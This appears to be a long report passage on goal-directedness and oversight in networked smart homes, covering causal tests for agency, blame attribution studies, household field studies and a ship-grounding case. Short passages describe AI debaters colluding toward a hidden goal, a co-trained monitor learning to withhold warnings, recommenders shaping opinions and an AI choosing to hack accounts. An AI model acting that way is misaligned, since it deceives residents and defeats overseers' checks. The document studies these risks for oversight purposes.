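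These three nodes don't show whether the mouse goes right because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each node with a mechanism variable, which determines how the node gets its value. The mechanism variable for the mouse's square is the slipperiness of the ice, the one for the cheese node is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the one for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy.

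An experimenter can now change one mechanism at a time. If the cheese is usually on the left, going left gives the mouse a 70 percent chance of getting it. Going left gives the same chance if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four, because a mouse that heads left will usually slide right. A mouse that learns of either change, perhaps over many trials, will switch to going left. The graph therefore gets arrows from the ice and the cheese to the mouse's policy.

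Two further checks separate what an agent values for itself from what it values as a means:

- The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice ineffective. If its policy still changed when the cheese moved, something other than the pursuit of cheese would be causing the change.

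Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But if its designers had known about the machine, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most AI systems trained by trial and error, whose policies stop changing when training ends.

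A thermostat that learns its schedule looks like a better candidate because its policy changes with the resident's adjustments, but it may fail the second check. It can still learn from the resident's attempts to turn up the heat during a block, even though its own commands have no effect then. In that case it is copying the resident's behaviour rather than pursuing the resident's comfort.

The test has demanding requirements. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues its goal optimally and that the observer can design the environments it acts in. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the test's result depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of the resident includes energy use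 but not the bill, it may show saving energy as the resident's final goal when the resident only wanted to save money.

### When several parts count as one agent

The causal test can apply to a group as well as a single device, but this requires a way to connect what the parts do to what the group does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) provide one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a group a collective agent when treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour.

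Their main standard of rationality is the best response, meaning a policy for which no other policy has a higher expected utility, given everything else in the model, including other agents' policies. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for an agent, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To count as an agent, a part must choose a best response in every set of circumstances the model allows, not only the ones that occur.

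Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in the same immediate situation under at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the empty goal that fits any behaviour. The mouse is non-trivial because it goes left on some kinds of ice and right on others.

They then compare a detailed model of several parts with a simpler model of one agent. A translation turns each state of the parts into a state of the simple model, and each change to the parts into a change to the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if making a change in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change first and using the simple model to predict the result. A model that fits only the usual course of events would fail as soon as someone changed a part.

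#### An actor and a critic

In a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, one part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's depends only on the critic's prediction for the chosen action, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

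Suppose one action earns a reward 30 percent of the time and another 70 percent. An accurate critic predicts these figures, and the actor takes the second action. If an experimenter swaps the odds, the critic changes its predictions and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that cared only about the reward would act the same way in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a one-agent model describes this system accurately, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that the model is a valid abstraction.

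The same arrangement could arise in a home without anyone planning it. One company's service might predict how likely residents are to complain about each heating setting, and another company's thermostat might choose the setting with the lowest prediction. Together they would work to reduce complaints, even though the thermostat only follows predictions that the service makes. An overseer who examined either product separately could miss that goal.

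A shared goal isn't always enough to justify modelling several agents as one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the one-agent model makes the wrong prediction. The model becomes valid if each agent chooses expecting the other to adapt. The method in *Discovering Agents* has the opposite weakness, because it can mistake a person and a robot with the same goal for one agent.

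#### A limit on emergent goals

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if each of its parts has a fixed policy, meaning one that stays the same however the rest of the world works. They assume that every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one, and that the simple model does not merge different inputs to the group into one.

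The condition about inputs matters because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a heater always switches on below 18 °C, but an observer records only whether each room is above or below 20 °C. In colder weather, the heater will run more often in the "below 20" rooms, as if its rule had changed. This happens because the observer has grouped rooms at 19 °C, where the heater stays off, with rooms at 15 °C, where it runs.

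This result is reassuring for homes, but its scope is narrow. Fixed trigger-action rules can have unexpected effects, such as a vacuum cleaner causing a door to unlock, but under these conditions they can't give the network a goal of its own. The proposition doesn't cover networks with parts that learn, or networks defined to include the people who rewrite the rules.

#### Countries that vote on pollution

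There are many intermediate cases between a single agent and a collection of unrelated parts. To show how one might measure them, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and its citizens cared about both their own country's pollution and the world's. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the countries would vote.

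They also built a simpler model that treated each country as one agent with one set of preferences. They trained it on 1,000 such changes, tested it on 500 new ones, and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the outcome without any change in preferences.

| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
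| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for them. The formula for that total has the same form as the single agent's, so the model was bound to be right in principle, and the small error mainly confirms that the training worked. The median vote is more informative because a country voting this way might not have acted like one agent. When a random citizen decides, both errors are large, partly because no model could predict who would be chosen.

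The simulation is deliberately simple, but it suggests that how a group combines its members' preferences matters more than whether they agree. A house that always follows the latest command may resemble the country with a random citizen in charge. If two partners' agents keep resetting the thermostat, its setting at any moment is little evidence of what the household wants.

### The cold bedroom under three boundaries

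The causal test gives different results for the thermostat, the tariff service and the whole house, and each result also depends on whether the people behind that system are included. The results in the table rely on the assumption that these people find out about the change and have good reason to respond.

| Inside the boundary | What changes | Response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | Lowering the target no longer saves energy | It still lowers the target after two hours | No |
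| The thermostat and its maker | The same | The maker changes the software | Yes |
| The tariff service | Peak demand moves to 20:00 | It still blocks the heat pump at 17:00 | No |
| The tariff service and the grid operator | The same | The operator moves the block | Yes |
| All the devices and the tariff service | The bedroom cools twice as fast | All the rules stay the same | No |
| All of these and the resident | The same | The resident heats the room before a nap | The resident is |

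The thermostat follows a fixed rule when it reacts to the hallway sensor and when it raises its target at 17:30. The test concerns changes to the rule, so these reactions don't satisfy it. The result is the same under Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, because a thermostat whose policy never varies can only be a trivial agent.

The proposition about fixed policies applies to the devices as a group. As long as nobody updates the software and the thermostat doesn't learn, the group has no goal beyond those of its makers and users, even if the cold bedroom looks intentional.

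The resident is an agent, but including them doesn't make the whole house an agent. The heat pump would have started at 17:30 if the house were trying to keep the bedroom warm, and the thermostat wouldn't have called for heat at the busiest time if the house were trying to protect the grid. The resident and the grid operator adapt to different things, and nothing in the network balances one against the other. Letting the resident buy an override might change this, because the heat pump would then run at peak hours only when the resident valued the warmth at more than the price. The house and the grid operator might then together behave more like one agent with a combined goal.

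### Goals, side effects, aims and interests

The cold bedroom was a side effect of the devices' actions, since neither the thermostat nor the tariff service would have followed a different rule if the room had stayed warm. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between effects that a decision happens to have and effects that a system is directed at. But if the grid operator shortened its blocks after learning that homes were getting too cold, the cold would no longer be just a side effect, because the temperature would matter to the operator, at least as a limit.

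A designer's aim is what someone wanted a device to achieve, and the device may not achieve it. The thermostat's designers wanted to save energy in empty houses, but on this evening the house wasn't empty and the lower target saved nothing.

A company's interest is its reason for having that aim. The thermostat's maker may care about energy because savings help sell thermostats. The check for means and ends also applies here. If the maker would drop the feature once customers stopped caring about their bills, saving energy is only a means to sales. Similarly, the grid operator's interest might be to avoid the cost of new cables, and the block is one way to do that.

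Companies can also build systems with goals they didn't intend. Kenton and colleagues discuss other researchers' proposal for a program that recommends content. It would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. But if the model is learned from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect opinions will change the model and therefore the recommendations. Because the recommendations adapt like this, the system can be read as influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

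A heating company could make the same mistake if it trained its software to minimise manual changes to the thermostat. People leave a thermostat alone when they are comfortable, but also when they have given up on it or can't find the control. If the software changed its behaviour according to what made people give up, discouraging them would be part of how it pursued its goal, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

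### More than predictability

By Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, a group can be an agent without containing anything that resembles a belief. They say people might see a market of buyers and sellers as one agent, or insects and the flowers they pollinate. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more in *Group Agency* (2011). As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise their view, a group agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process them. Its members don't have to share beliefs or desires.

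A company can meet these requirements through its accounts, adopted plans and decision-making procedures, even if its directors disagree. In the cold house, the thermostat has a target temperature and records that the house is empty, and the tariff service has a timetable, but no part combines these to decide what the house should do. On this view, the house therefore wouldn't be an agent, even if a single goal predicted its behaviour.

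A house with a coordinating agent comes closer to being a group agent, because the coordinator combines the devices' states and the residents' instructions into a plan that an overseer could inspect. But the group agent would include only the devices that follow the plan, so it would exclude the heat pump whenever the tariff service blocks the pump.

### Whom people see as the cause

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle reject the search for agency inside a system. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the social or legal setting. They also warn that calling an AI system an agent can help its developer avoid blame. The warning applies to homes, where saying "the house decided" doesn't identify anyone who could change anything. But how people describe the tariff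 service doesn't determine whether the grid operator would move the block when the peak moved. The causal test can therefore make it harder to avoid blame, because it leads from the device to the people who would change its rules.

In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) used two experiments to test whether people who respond socially to a computer are responding to an imagined person behind it. In one study, everyone had the same interaction, but some believed they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, so Sundar and Nass concluded that people normally treat the computer itself as the source.

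Those participants had one machine in front of them. Solomon and Wash, in *Understanding User Source Orientation*, point out that an internet-connected device also involves servers, engineers, companies and advertisers. They argue that people can't attend to all of these, so they must orient themselves to a few. In the cold house, the thermostat is an obvious choice because it hangs on the wall and has a display, while the tariff service is invisible.

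In a more recent paper, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) measured how people divide causation between several parties. Participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party as a cause from 0 to 100. When the user had only told the AI to make money and the AI chose the method, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. In another experiment, where the user ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 82 and the AI's was 62. So when the user chose both the goal and the method, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, even though the AI was closer to the harm.

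Adding parties to the story changed the ratings, mainly the user's. When Carro and Lagnado included a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. The user's rating fell, but the AI's hardly changed. They also divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating then dropped from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. The language model received 69 and the tool 78, close to the undivided AI's 80. Carro and Lagnado report that division made the AI seem less of a cause, but their comparison uses only the language model's rating.

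This suggests that the way a company describes a network could affect whom people blame. The person who wrote the rule may seem less important if a notification lists five devices than if it mentions "your automation", even if both descriptions are accurate. The parallel is limited, because the participants read exactly what each party had done and the AI had deliberately broken the law, whereas in the cold house nobody intended harm and the resident doesn't know which parties were involved.

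Research on household products has concentrated on single products. *Public perceptions of smart products summary report*, published by the British government, describes experiments in which people judged failures of individual smart products. A related document, *Smart products labelling marketing and framing*, presents blame as a choice between the user, the manufacturer and the market regulator. The grid operator would fit none of these categories. An experiment on the cold bedroom would have to let participants blame the thermostat, its maker, the house, another member of the household or the grid operator, and vary how much of the network they could see. Field studies in homes have recorded people blaming the wrong device or person.

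### What a goal would change for an overseer

Whether a system has a goal matters most after someone has corrected it. If the cold bedroom is a side effect of fixed rules, the resident can add a bed sensor that stops the thermostat from lowering its target temperature. This correction may interact badly with other rules, but nothing in the house will look for a way around it.

The grid operator is different because it adapts. If a regulator gave every household unlimited free overrides, the operator would still need to reduce the evening load. It might start the blocks earlier, raise its prices or withdraw the cheap tariff. An overseer of an agent has to consider what the agent will do next, and may have to change the agent's incentives as well as its current rule.

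A network can be unsafe even if it has no goal, and the lack of a goal doesn't settle who is legally responsible. The bedroom reached 16 °C though no device had that temperature as its goal. The problem would have shown up immediately in a temperature reading but not in a search for hidden goals.

Overseers may sometimes want evidence that several systems do not form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge spot errors. The method could fail if the debaters in effect worked together towards another goal. A smaller version of this problem could arise in a home where a monitor warns the resident when the heating isn't working. If the company trained the monitor and the thermostat together to reduce complaints, the monitor might learn not to warn the resident. An overseer could reduce this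 risk by leaving the monitor out of the training and keeping its rule fixed.

Testing for goals directly is easiest in a simulation, where a researcher can move the peak or change how fast a room cools. Rajcic and Søgaard also recommend simulations, though they concede that conditions may drift from what the simulation assumed. A resident can't move the evening peak to see what the grid operator does, but an overseer with access to the operator's records could look for times when conditions changed on their own. If the operator moved the block when the peak moved, but left it alone when customers reported cold bedrooms, that would be good evidence that the operator was managing the load and treating the cold as a side effect.

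## Do residents know what their homes are doing?

The cold bedroom is an invented case, but researchers have followed real households that live with learning thermostats, heat pumps and linked devices from several makers. Their studies describe in some detail what people noticed, how they explained it and what they did next. None covered more than 19 homes, so they can't show how common such problems are.

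### A visit becomes a habit

*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) is a study of people who owned the original Nest, which the paper calls the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it.

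One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat added the change to its schedule as if it were a lasting preference. He told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

The family knew the daughter was a guest and would leave, but the thermostat received only a time and a temperature. Yang and Newman accept that more sensors, such as ones that detect visitors, would help, but they argue that some events are too rare to form a pattern. Rogers made a similar prediction in 2006. People with steadier lives had less trouble. Nine participants, many of whom kept regular schedules, found the Nest remembered their settings well enough. Eight others were dissatisfied with what it had learned.

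Like the thermostat in the cold bedroom, the Nest treated the home as empty after about two hours without movement. One man working at home in summer felt the room grow hot and found that it had reached about 80 °F (27 °C). He set the temperature back to 73 °F (23 °C) and switched the feature off. Even so, he walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he discovered that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out.

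The opposite error was harder to notice. In four of the ten diary homes, the feature at some point failed to turn on when everyone was out, which wasted energy. One participant found this out only after several days, during the hottest week.

Owners came up with theories about such failures but had few ways to test them. One man suspected that he had taught the thermostat to stop switching to Away by repeatedly telling it he was still at home. Months later he decided that it was in a bad place for detecting people. Another man deleted some temporary changes from his schedule. The learning then seemed to stop, and he concluded that this was "probably my fault".

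People who saved energy mostly did so by looking at the heating and cooling history and changing something themselves. One man saw that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the target temperature by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. But most participants paid less attention to the history once they had settled on a schedule.

Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostats, 18 were men. Yang and Newman had looked for a more balanced group but found few women who had bought a Nest or considered themselves its main user. Most participants were also good with technology, and most were fairly well off, since the Nest cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. These owners had chosen the Nest and were keen to understand it, so their confusion probably isn't due to a lack of skill or interest.

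### Three remedies

Yang and Newman propose three remedies but didn't test them. One is exception flagging, where a person marks a change as a one-off and the thermostat doesn't learn from it. The family with the visiting daughter could have done this easily. It is harder when people don't yet know a situation is unusual. The resident of the cold bedroom who turns the thermostat up to 23 °C at 17:30 may find out only later that a block was the cause. People could flag such changes afterwards, but Yang and Newman aren't sure when a device should ask them to.

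Incidental intelligibility means giving people small pieces of explanation while they are using the device for something else. Until something went wrong, owners of the Nest thermostat weren't interested in how it learned, and few would have read a manual about it. A thermostat could instead show a short message when someone turns the dial, such as "If you do this again tomorrow, evenings will be warmer from now on". The person could then decide whether they wanted that.

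The third proposal, constrained engagement, is to ask for people's attention occasionally but strictly limit how much they need to give. Yang and Newman expected homes to contain dozens or even hundreds of such services, so no single service could require much attention. They thought the Nest had mostly got this right, because its display, phone app and energy history made checking easy and even enjoyable.

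The newest Nest lets the owner approve each schedule change, which would stop a guest's preference from becoming permanent if the owner reads the prompt. But all of these remedies concern one device and its owner. Exception flagging wouldn't have warmed the cold bedroom, because the thermostat hadn't learned anything wrong that day.

### From dashboards to exceptions

The fading interest that Yang and Newman saw also appeared in a much longer study. Jakobi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability*, gave 12 households do-it-yourself smart home systems and followed them for two years. At first, participants wanted detailed information and looked for it on a web dashboard. Later they turned to phones or ambient displays and settled into management by exception, checking the system only when something was going wrong.

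*Kids, Cats, and Control* (Abbott, Dev and colleagues, 2023) covers the early phase. Eight people installed identical kits with lights, a camera, an alarm and several sensors, all viewable on one tablet dashboard, and were interviewed weekly for five weeks. Most said they checked the dashboard regularly, some daily, but they rarely did more than look, dim a light or arm the alarm. The paper is inconsistent about whether the habit lasted. Its introduction reports that people used the dashboard less over time, but its findings describe regular checks. The study relied on what participants said, so there are no usage records to show which account is right.

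The two-year study partly supports calm technology, because these households eventually paid little attention to their systems until they needed them. A design that required daily attention would have suited them poorly. However, they had first spent time with the detailed dashboard, which may have taught them what normal operation looked like. If so, someone who moves in later and sees only the quiet display would be less able to tell when something is wrong.

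Management by exception also works only if residents can recognize a failure. In *Signs of Appropriation*, Chagas, Redmiles and de Souza describe a four-week diary study from 2017. They gave 11 students a voice assistant, a lamp, a smart plug, a motion sensor and a push button, all from different makers, which the students linked with trigger-action rules. Most of the students were probably more at ease with computers than the average resident. The researchers initially marked about 430 possible breakdowns in the diaries and interviews, or roughly ten per student per week. That rate is probably higher than in an ordinary home, because the students were beginners and their weekly tasks encouraged them to experiment.

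One student wrote rules to turn his lamp off when he left home and on when he returned, but he entered the wrong location. The lamp stayed on all day for about ten days. Whenever he left, a similar rule for his smart plug ran correctly and sent a notification to his phone, which he took as confirmation that the lamp had gone off. The lamp was on when he came home, as he expected, and he was delighted with it. He found the mistake only when he happened to see that the lamp's rule for leaving had "never run".

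Everything the student saw agreed with his belief, so he had no reason to look more closely. He wouldn't have seen an error message either, because a rule that waits for an event in the wrong place doesn't produce one. Likewise, neither company's software would have had an error to report in the case of the cold bedroom.

Jakobi and colleagues also conclude that a system should explain itself in socially meaningful rather than technically complete terms, for instance by relating its actions to the household's activities and routines. For the cold bedroom, "The heating is off until seven, so the bedroom will be cold when you get up" would be more useful than a list of device states, but a program would need information that someone was in bed to produce it.

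### Living around the automation

People often deal with a problem without finding out its cause. For *The everyday enactment of interfaces* (2023), Van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues visited 11 Dutch homes with heat pumps and other automated equipment in March and April 2022. During visits of about an hour and a half, residents gave a tour and acted out their daily routines. Nine of the homes were rented, so those residents hadn't chosen the equipment and had little power to replace it.

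Some conflicts arose because a generally sensible design didn't suit the moment. In one bedroom, fans in the heating unit sometimes started loudly at night to correct a small change in temperature. The couple would quickly press the buttons and go back to sleep. Their system also heated a tank of water only once every 24 hours, which wasn't enough for a family of six. The family planned showers around the children's football practice, and the youngest once had to take a cold one.

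In other homes, the system seemed to be working, but the residents were unhappy with the result. Louise, who took part in the study, had a display that rated the indoor climate as good, but she felt a constant draught and wanted less ventilation. Another couple kept waking up because a neighbour's cat set off the motion sensor for their hallway lights. The sensor was working, but the designers had assumed that anything moving in a hallway at night would need light.

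The residents found many ways around such problems. In one family's storage room, the light stayed off during the day because its sensor detected daylight, even though the room was too dark to see in. The family hung a blind they could pull down to darken the sensor. In the same home, a father and son found a hidden settings page meant for engineers and used it to quieten the ventilation, but it later returned to normal by itself. Technicians had remote access to the equipment in six of the homes, including this one.

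Van Beek and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't try to eliminate all such conflicts, because nobody can decide in advance what will suit every household and conflicts give people a chance to adapt the system. This is a good argument for adjustable equipment, but the workarounds have drawbacks. The family with the storage room added an electric heater because their son liked his room at 25 or 26 °C while he worked. The heater may have used up some of the energy the heat pump was meant to save. A workaround can also hide the problem from those who could fix it, since the landlord's records for the storage room would show a light sensor that worked perfectly.

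The researchers asked adults to recall these conflicts instead of observing them directly, and they were looking for problems, so the study can't show how much of the time the homes ran smoothly.

### What a sensor record means

A record of the hallway lights would show movement at night, but only someone who knew about the neighbour's cat could explain it. *This has to be the cats* (Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues, 2016) studied how people explain sensor data to outsiders. It found that interpreting the data takes knowledge of the particular situation, which people have to supply before anyone else can use the data. A support technician or an AI agent reading the log of the cold bedroom would face the same difficulty, because "No movement since 15:00" could mean a nap, a shopping trip or an afternoon spent reading.

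Residents' knowledge of their household isn't enough when the cause of a problem lies inside the system. *A Room With an Overview* (Norval and Singh, 2024) reports three studies of what information would help. In the first, 126 people read about smart home problems and said what they would want to know. In one story, windows opened on a freezing night because one of three temperature sensors read far too high. In about half of the answers, people asked which data source had triggered the windows. In another story, a front door didn't lock after dark because the lock could still detect the owner's phone several rooms away. In 44 percent of the answers to that one, people asked how to prevent it from happening again.

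They then held two workshops, with five and six participants, to design an app that would answer such questions. The groups worked separately but came up with many of the same features, including a status indicator, lists of devices and rooms, and a log of events.

Finally, Norval and Singh combined the two designs and showed the new screens to 56 new people. One set of screens covered a light bulb that flashed and changed colour by itself. The log showed commands arriving from overseas, and 66 percent of participants correctly concluded that there had been a security breach. The other set covered gardening adverts that appeared on a television soon after the household had installed a doorbell camera. Here 91 percent understood that the adverts came from viewing and shopping history and had nothing to do with the doorbell.

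The first result is less encouraging than it sounds, because at least 13 of the 56 participants (23 percent) were wrong and at least somewhat confident in their answer. Nineteen gave the wrong explanation for the bulb, usually a technical fault, but only six said they weren't at all confident. A resident who made the same mistake might replace the bulb and leave the intruder's access in place.

The task would probably be harder in a real home. The researchers took participants through the right screens in the right order, and those screens contained the answer. A resident has to decide where to look, and sometimes the necessary record belongs to another company. The participants also weren't sitting in a cold room or looking at a flashing lamp, so the study doesn't show whether they would have opened the app at all.

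The 56 participants divided 100 points among five types of feature, giving an average of 24 to notifications and 15 to tools for exploring what the home was doing. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the order fits management by exception.

### People who didn't install the system

Most of these studies depend on the person who wanted the technology. Yang and Newman interviewed a second member of the household in only four homes. They found that other occupants often used the Nest like their old thermostat. One man programmed it by hand because he didn't want it to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low. His relatives could still turn the dial, but their preferences wouldn't shape the schedule.

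In every shared home in the study by Abbott and colleagues, the person who had signed up was in charge of the devices. One woman gave her roommate the code for the tablet, but the roommate was interested only in the kitchen lights. A father showed his wife how to watch the living room camera, but she never used the system. These accounts come from the people who signed up, and the other residents might have given different reasons.

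Relying on one person makes oversight fragile. If that person is away, others in the home may not know which app controls the heating. Seven of the eight participants said they would ask a friend or relative for help with a technical problem, and none mentioned contacting the manufacturer. One young man kept the passwords of his parents and grandparents and could fix some of their devices from four hours' drive away. When he moved out of his parents' home, he removed his own access to their cameras, but that decision was left to him.

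Children depend on adults in a similar way. In one of the Dutch homes, a boy liked to sleep with the landing light on, but the light switched itself off after a short time. His parents locked it on every evening and unlocked it when they went upstairs.

A record that helps one person understand the house can also expose another. In *Living with Interpersonal Data*, Goulden, Tolmie and colleagues argue that "interpersonal data", which a group produces and which affect the group, make people in shared homes newly observable and accountable to one another. A log that explains why the heating went down at 17:00 may also reveal when a partner or teenager left the house. Restricting the log to the owner hides this from the rest of the household but not from the owner, and it prevents everyone else from finding out why they are cold.

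Guests have even fewer options. Avdic and Vermeulen (2019), in *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers*, surveyed 117 people and interviewed 12 owners. The owners were fairly comfortable sharing their speakers, but visitors were often reluctant to use them. The owners said some guests weren't interested, some worried about recordings, and some thought the speaker was a toy. If the person asleep in the cold bedroom were a guest, they would have no account and would probably never have heard of the tariff. They could turn up the thermostat, but it might learn from them, as the Nest did from the daughter's visit.

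A care worker is in a different position, because using the devices may be part of the job. In *Distributed agency in smart homecare interactions*, Albert and Hall (2024) analysed in detail how a care worker and a disabled person used a virtual assistant to coordinate everyday tasks. They found that agency was spread across all the participants, including the assistant, so it would be misleading to say that only a human or only a computer was acting. They also recommend adapting cheap consumer technology over developing expensive care robots. This is only one case, but it shows why a design for one "user" may not suit a home where two people carry out a task together. If the assistant stopped working, both people would need to know what it had already done.

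Assistants built on language models haven't removed this difficulty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and identified 118 cases in which an assistant designed around one user came to involve other people and created a risk. For example, a shared assistant may attribute one person's history to another and apply the wrong preferences, or reveal to one person what another told it. Researchers had implemented or tested a response to the risk in 32 of the cases (27 percent) and had only proposed one in another 70.

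Only six of the 118 cases concerned households or families, compared with 31 in companies and other organisations. Chen and colleagues included only studies that described a risk, so these numbers don't show how often assistants cause harm. One tested response is for the assistant to recognise each speaker and keep separate profiles. According to the review, telling apart people with similar voices is a reported problem that remains untested. This could matter a good deal in families, whose members often sound alike.

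### How far the findings apply to AI-run homes

The thermostat, dashboard and heat pump studies took place between 2012 and 2022, before language models could run a home's devices, so some of their findings are out of date. The Nest made its mistake with the visiting daughter because it could learn only from the dial. A family can tell a coordinating agent, "She's staying until Sunday, so keep it cooler until then", and the agent can undo the change on Monday.

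The agent still has to find out that there is a visitor. Someone could tell it, but that person may be the guest, a child or a care worker whom the agent doesn't recognise. The agent might infer a visit from cameras or messages, but it would be watching people who never agreed to be watched.

The findings about attention probably carry over best to AI agents, because they reflect how people spend their time more than how a particular device works. If households lost interest in systems they had installed themselves and regularly had to fix, they are unlikely to pay closer attention to an agent that usually gets things right. It is less clear how an agent would affect people's explanations. Some of Norval and Singh's participants were confident in a wrong answer after reading a log. A fluent but mistaken agent could make that more common, while an accurate one could make it rarer by pointing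 out the overseas commands that those participants had misread. To find out, researchers would have to follow households with such agents for a year or more, as Jakobi and colleagues did with older systems, and interview every member.

### Noticing, explaining and intervening

Residents who notice a problem sometimes can't explain it, or can explain it but can't do anything about it. The table compares five cases from the field studies.

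| What happened | When the resident noticed | Whether they could explain it | Whether they could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling cut back while a man worked at home (Yang and Newman) | Once the room was hot | Yes, he suspected the Away feature | Yes, but the air conditioner later cooled an empty home |
| Fans started at night (van Beek and colleagues) | At once | Only that it happened "by itself" | Yes, each time |
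| A lamp didn't turn off when a student left (Chagas and colleagues) | After about ten days | Yes, once he saw that the rule had never run | Yes |
| A lamp kept turning on by itself (Chagas and colleagues) | At once | After about three weeks, by chance | Yes, each time, and for good once he knew the cause |
| Lights came on during a holiday (Avdic and Vermeulen) | While away, on his phone | He knew that the speaker had done it | Not for a week |

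People quickly noticed effects they could feel, hear or see, such as a hot room, a noisy fan or a lamp that woke them. They were much slower to notice what happened while they were out, such as an air conditioner cooling an empty home. Alerts would therefore be most useful for effects that nobody is there to feel. Alerts would also help people who are asleep or can't easily feel or report the cold, though the alert might then have to go to someone else.

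Explaining a device's behaviour was harder, even for people with technical training. The student whose lamp kept turning on could rule out an alarm and talking in his sleep, but he had no way to find out what had sent the command. He had accidentally switched on a setting in the lamp's own app that imitates daylight, and he discovered it while playing with the app for another reason. One of the speaker owners found that his speaker had stopped recognising a command to turn on the light in a particular room, though the command had worked the month before. He assumed an update was responsible but couldn't tell whether it had changed the lights or the speaker, which came from different companies.

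Residents could intervene most easily when the problem was in the same room and a control was within reach. The Dutch couple could silence their fans while half asleep, without knowing why the fans had started. The man on holiday could see on his phone that his speaker had turned the lights on, but he had no way to turn them off. The lights did little damage in a week, but he worried about what would have happened if he had connected an oven.

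## Do trained crews notice when linked automation goes wrong?

Unlike residents, ships' officers and airline pilots are trained and required to watch their automation, so their accidents show whether training and duty are enough. In two accidents that official investigators reconstructed in detail, one automated part relied on a false signal from another, and experienced crews noticed too late.

### The Royal Majesty

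On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next evening, in clear weather, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) west of where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began 52 minutes after departure, when the cable from the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked.

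Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. This was a sensible backup when engineers designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was complete. But the estimates didn't correct for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted seventeen miles in 33½ hours, or only about half a knot (1 km/h).

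The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It beeped for one second, displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL", changed a marker in its data from "valid" to "invalid", and closed a switch that could have set off a louder alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The autopilot, made by a different manufacturer, received the "invalid" marker, but its software didn't read it. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blanks or a position that never changed. The receiver's designers assumed that any device using its data would check the marker. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to report dead reckoning.

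Both products worked as designed, but the warning attached to the position was lost when the position passed from one to the other. The autopilot then steered by the estimates, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned route. The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed measurements, so they matched until the ship reached the shoal.

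| Check | Where its information came from | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | The same compass and speed measurements as the false position | The two estimates agreed |
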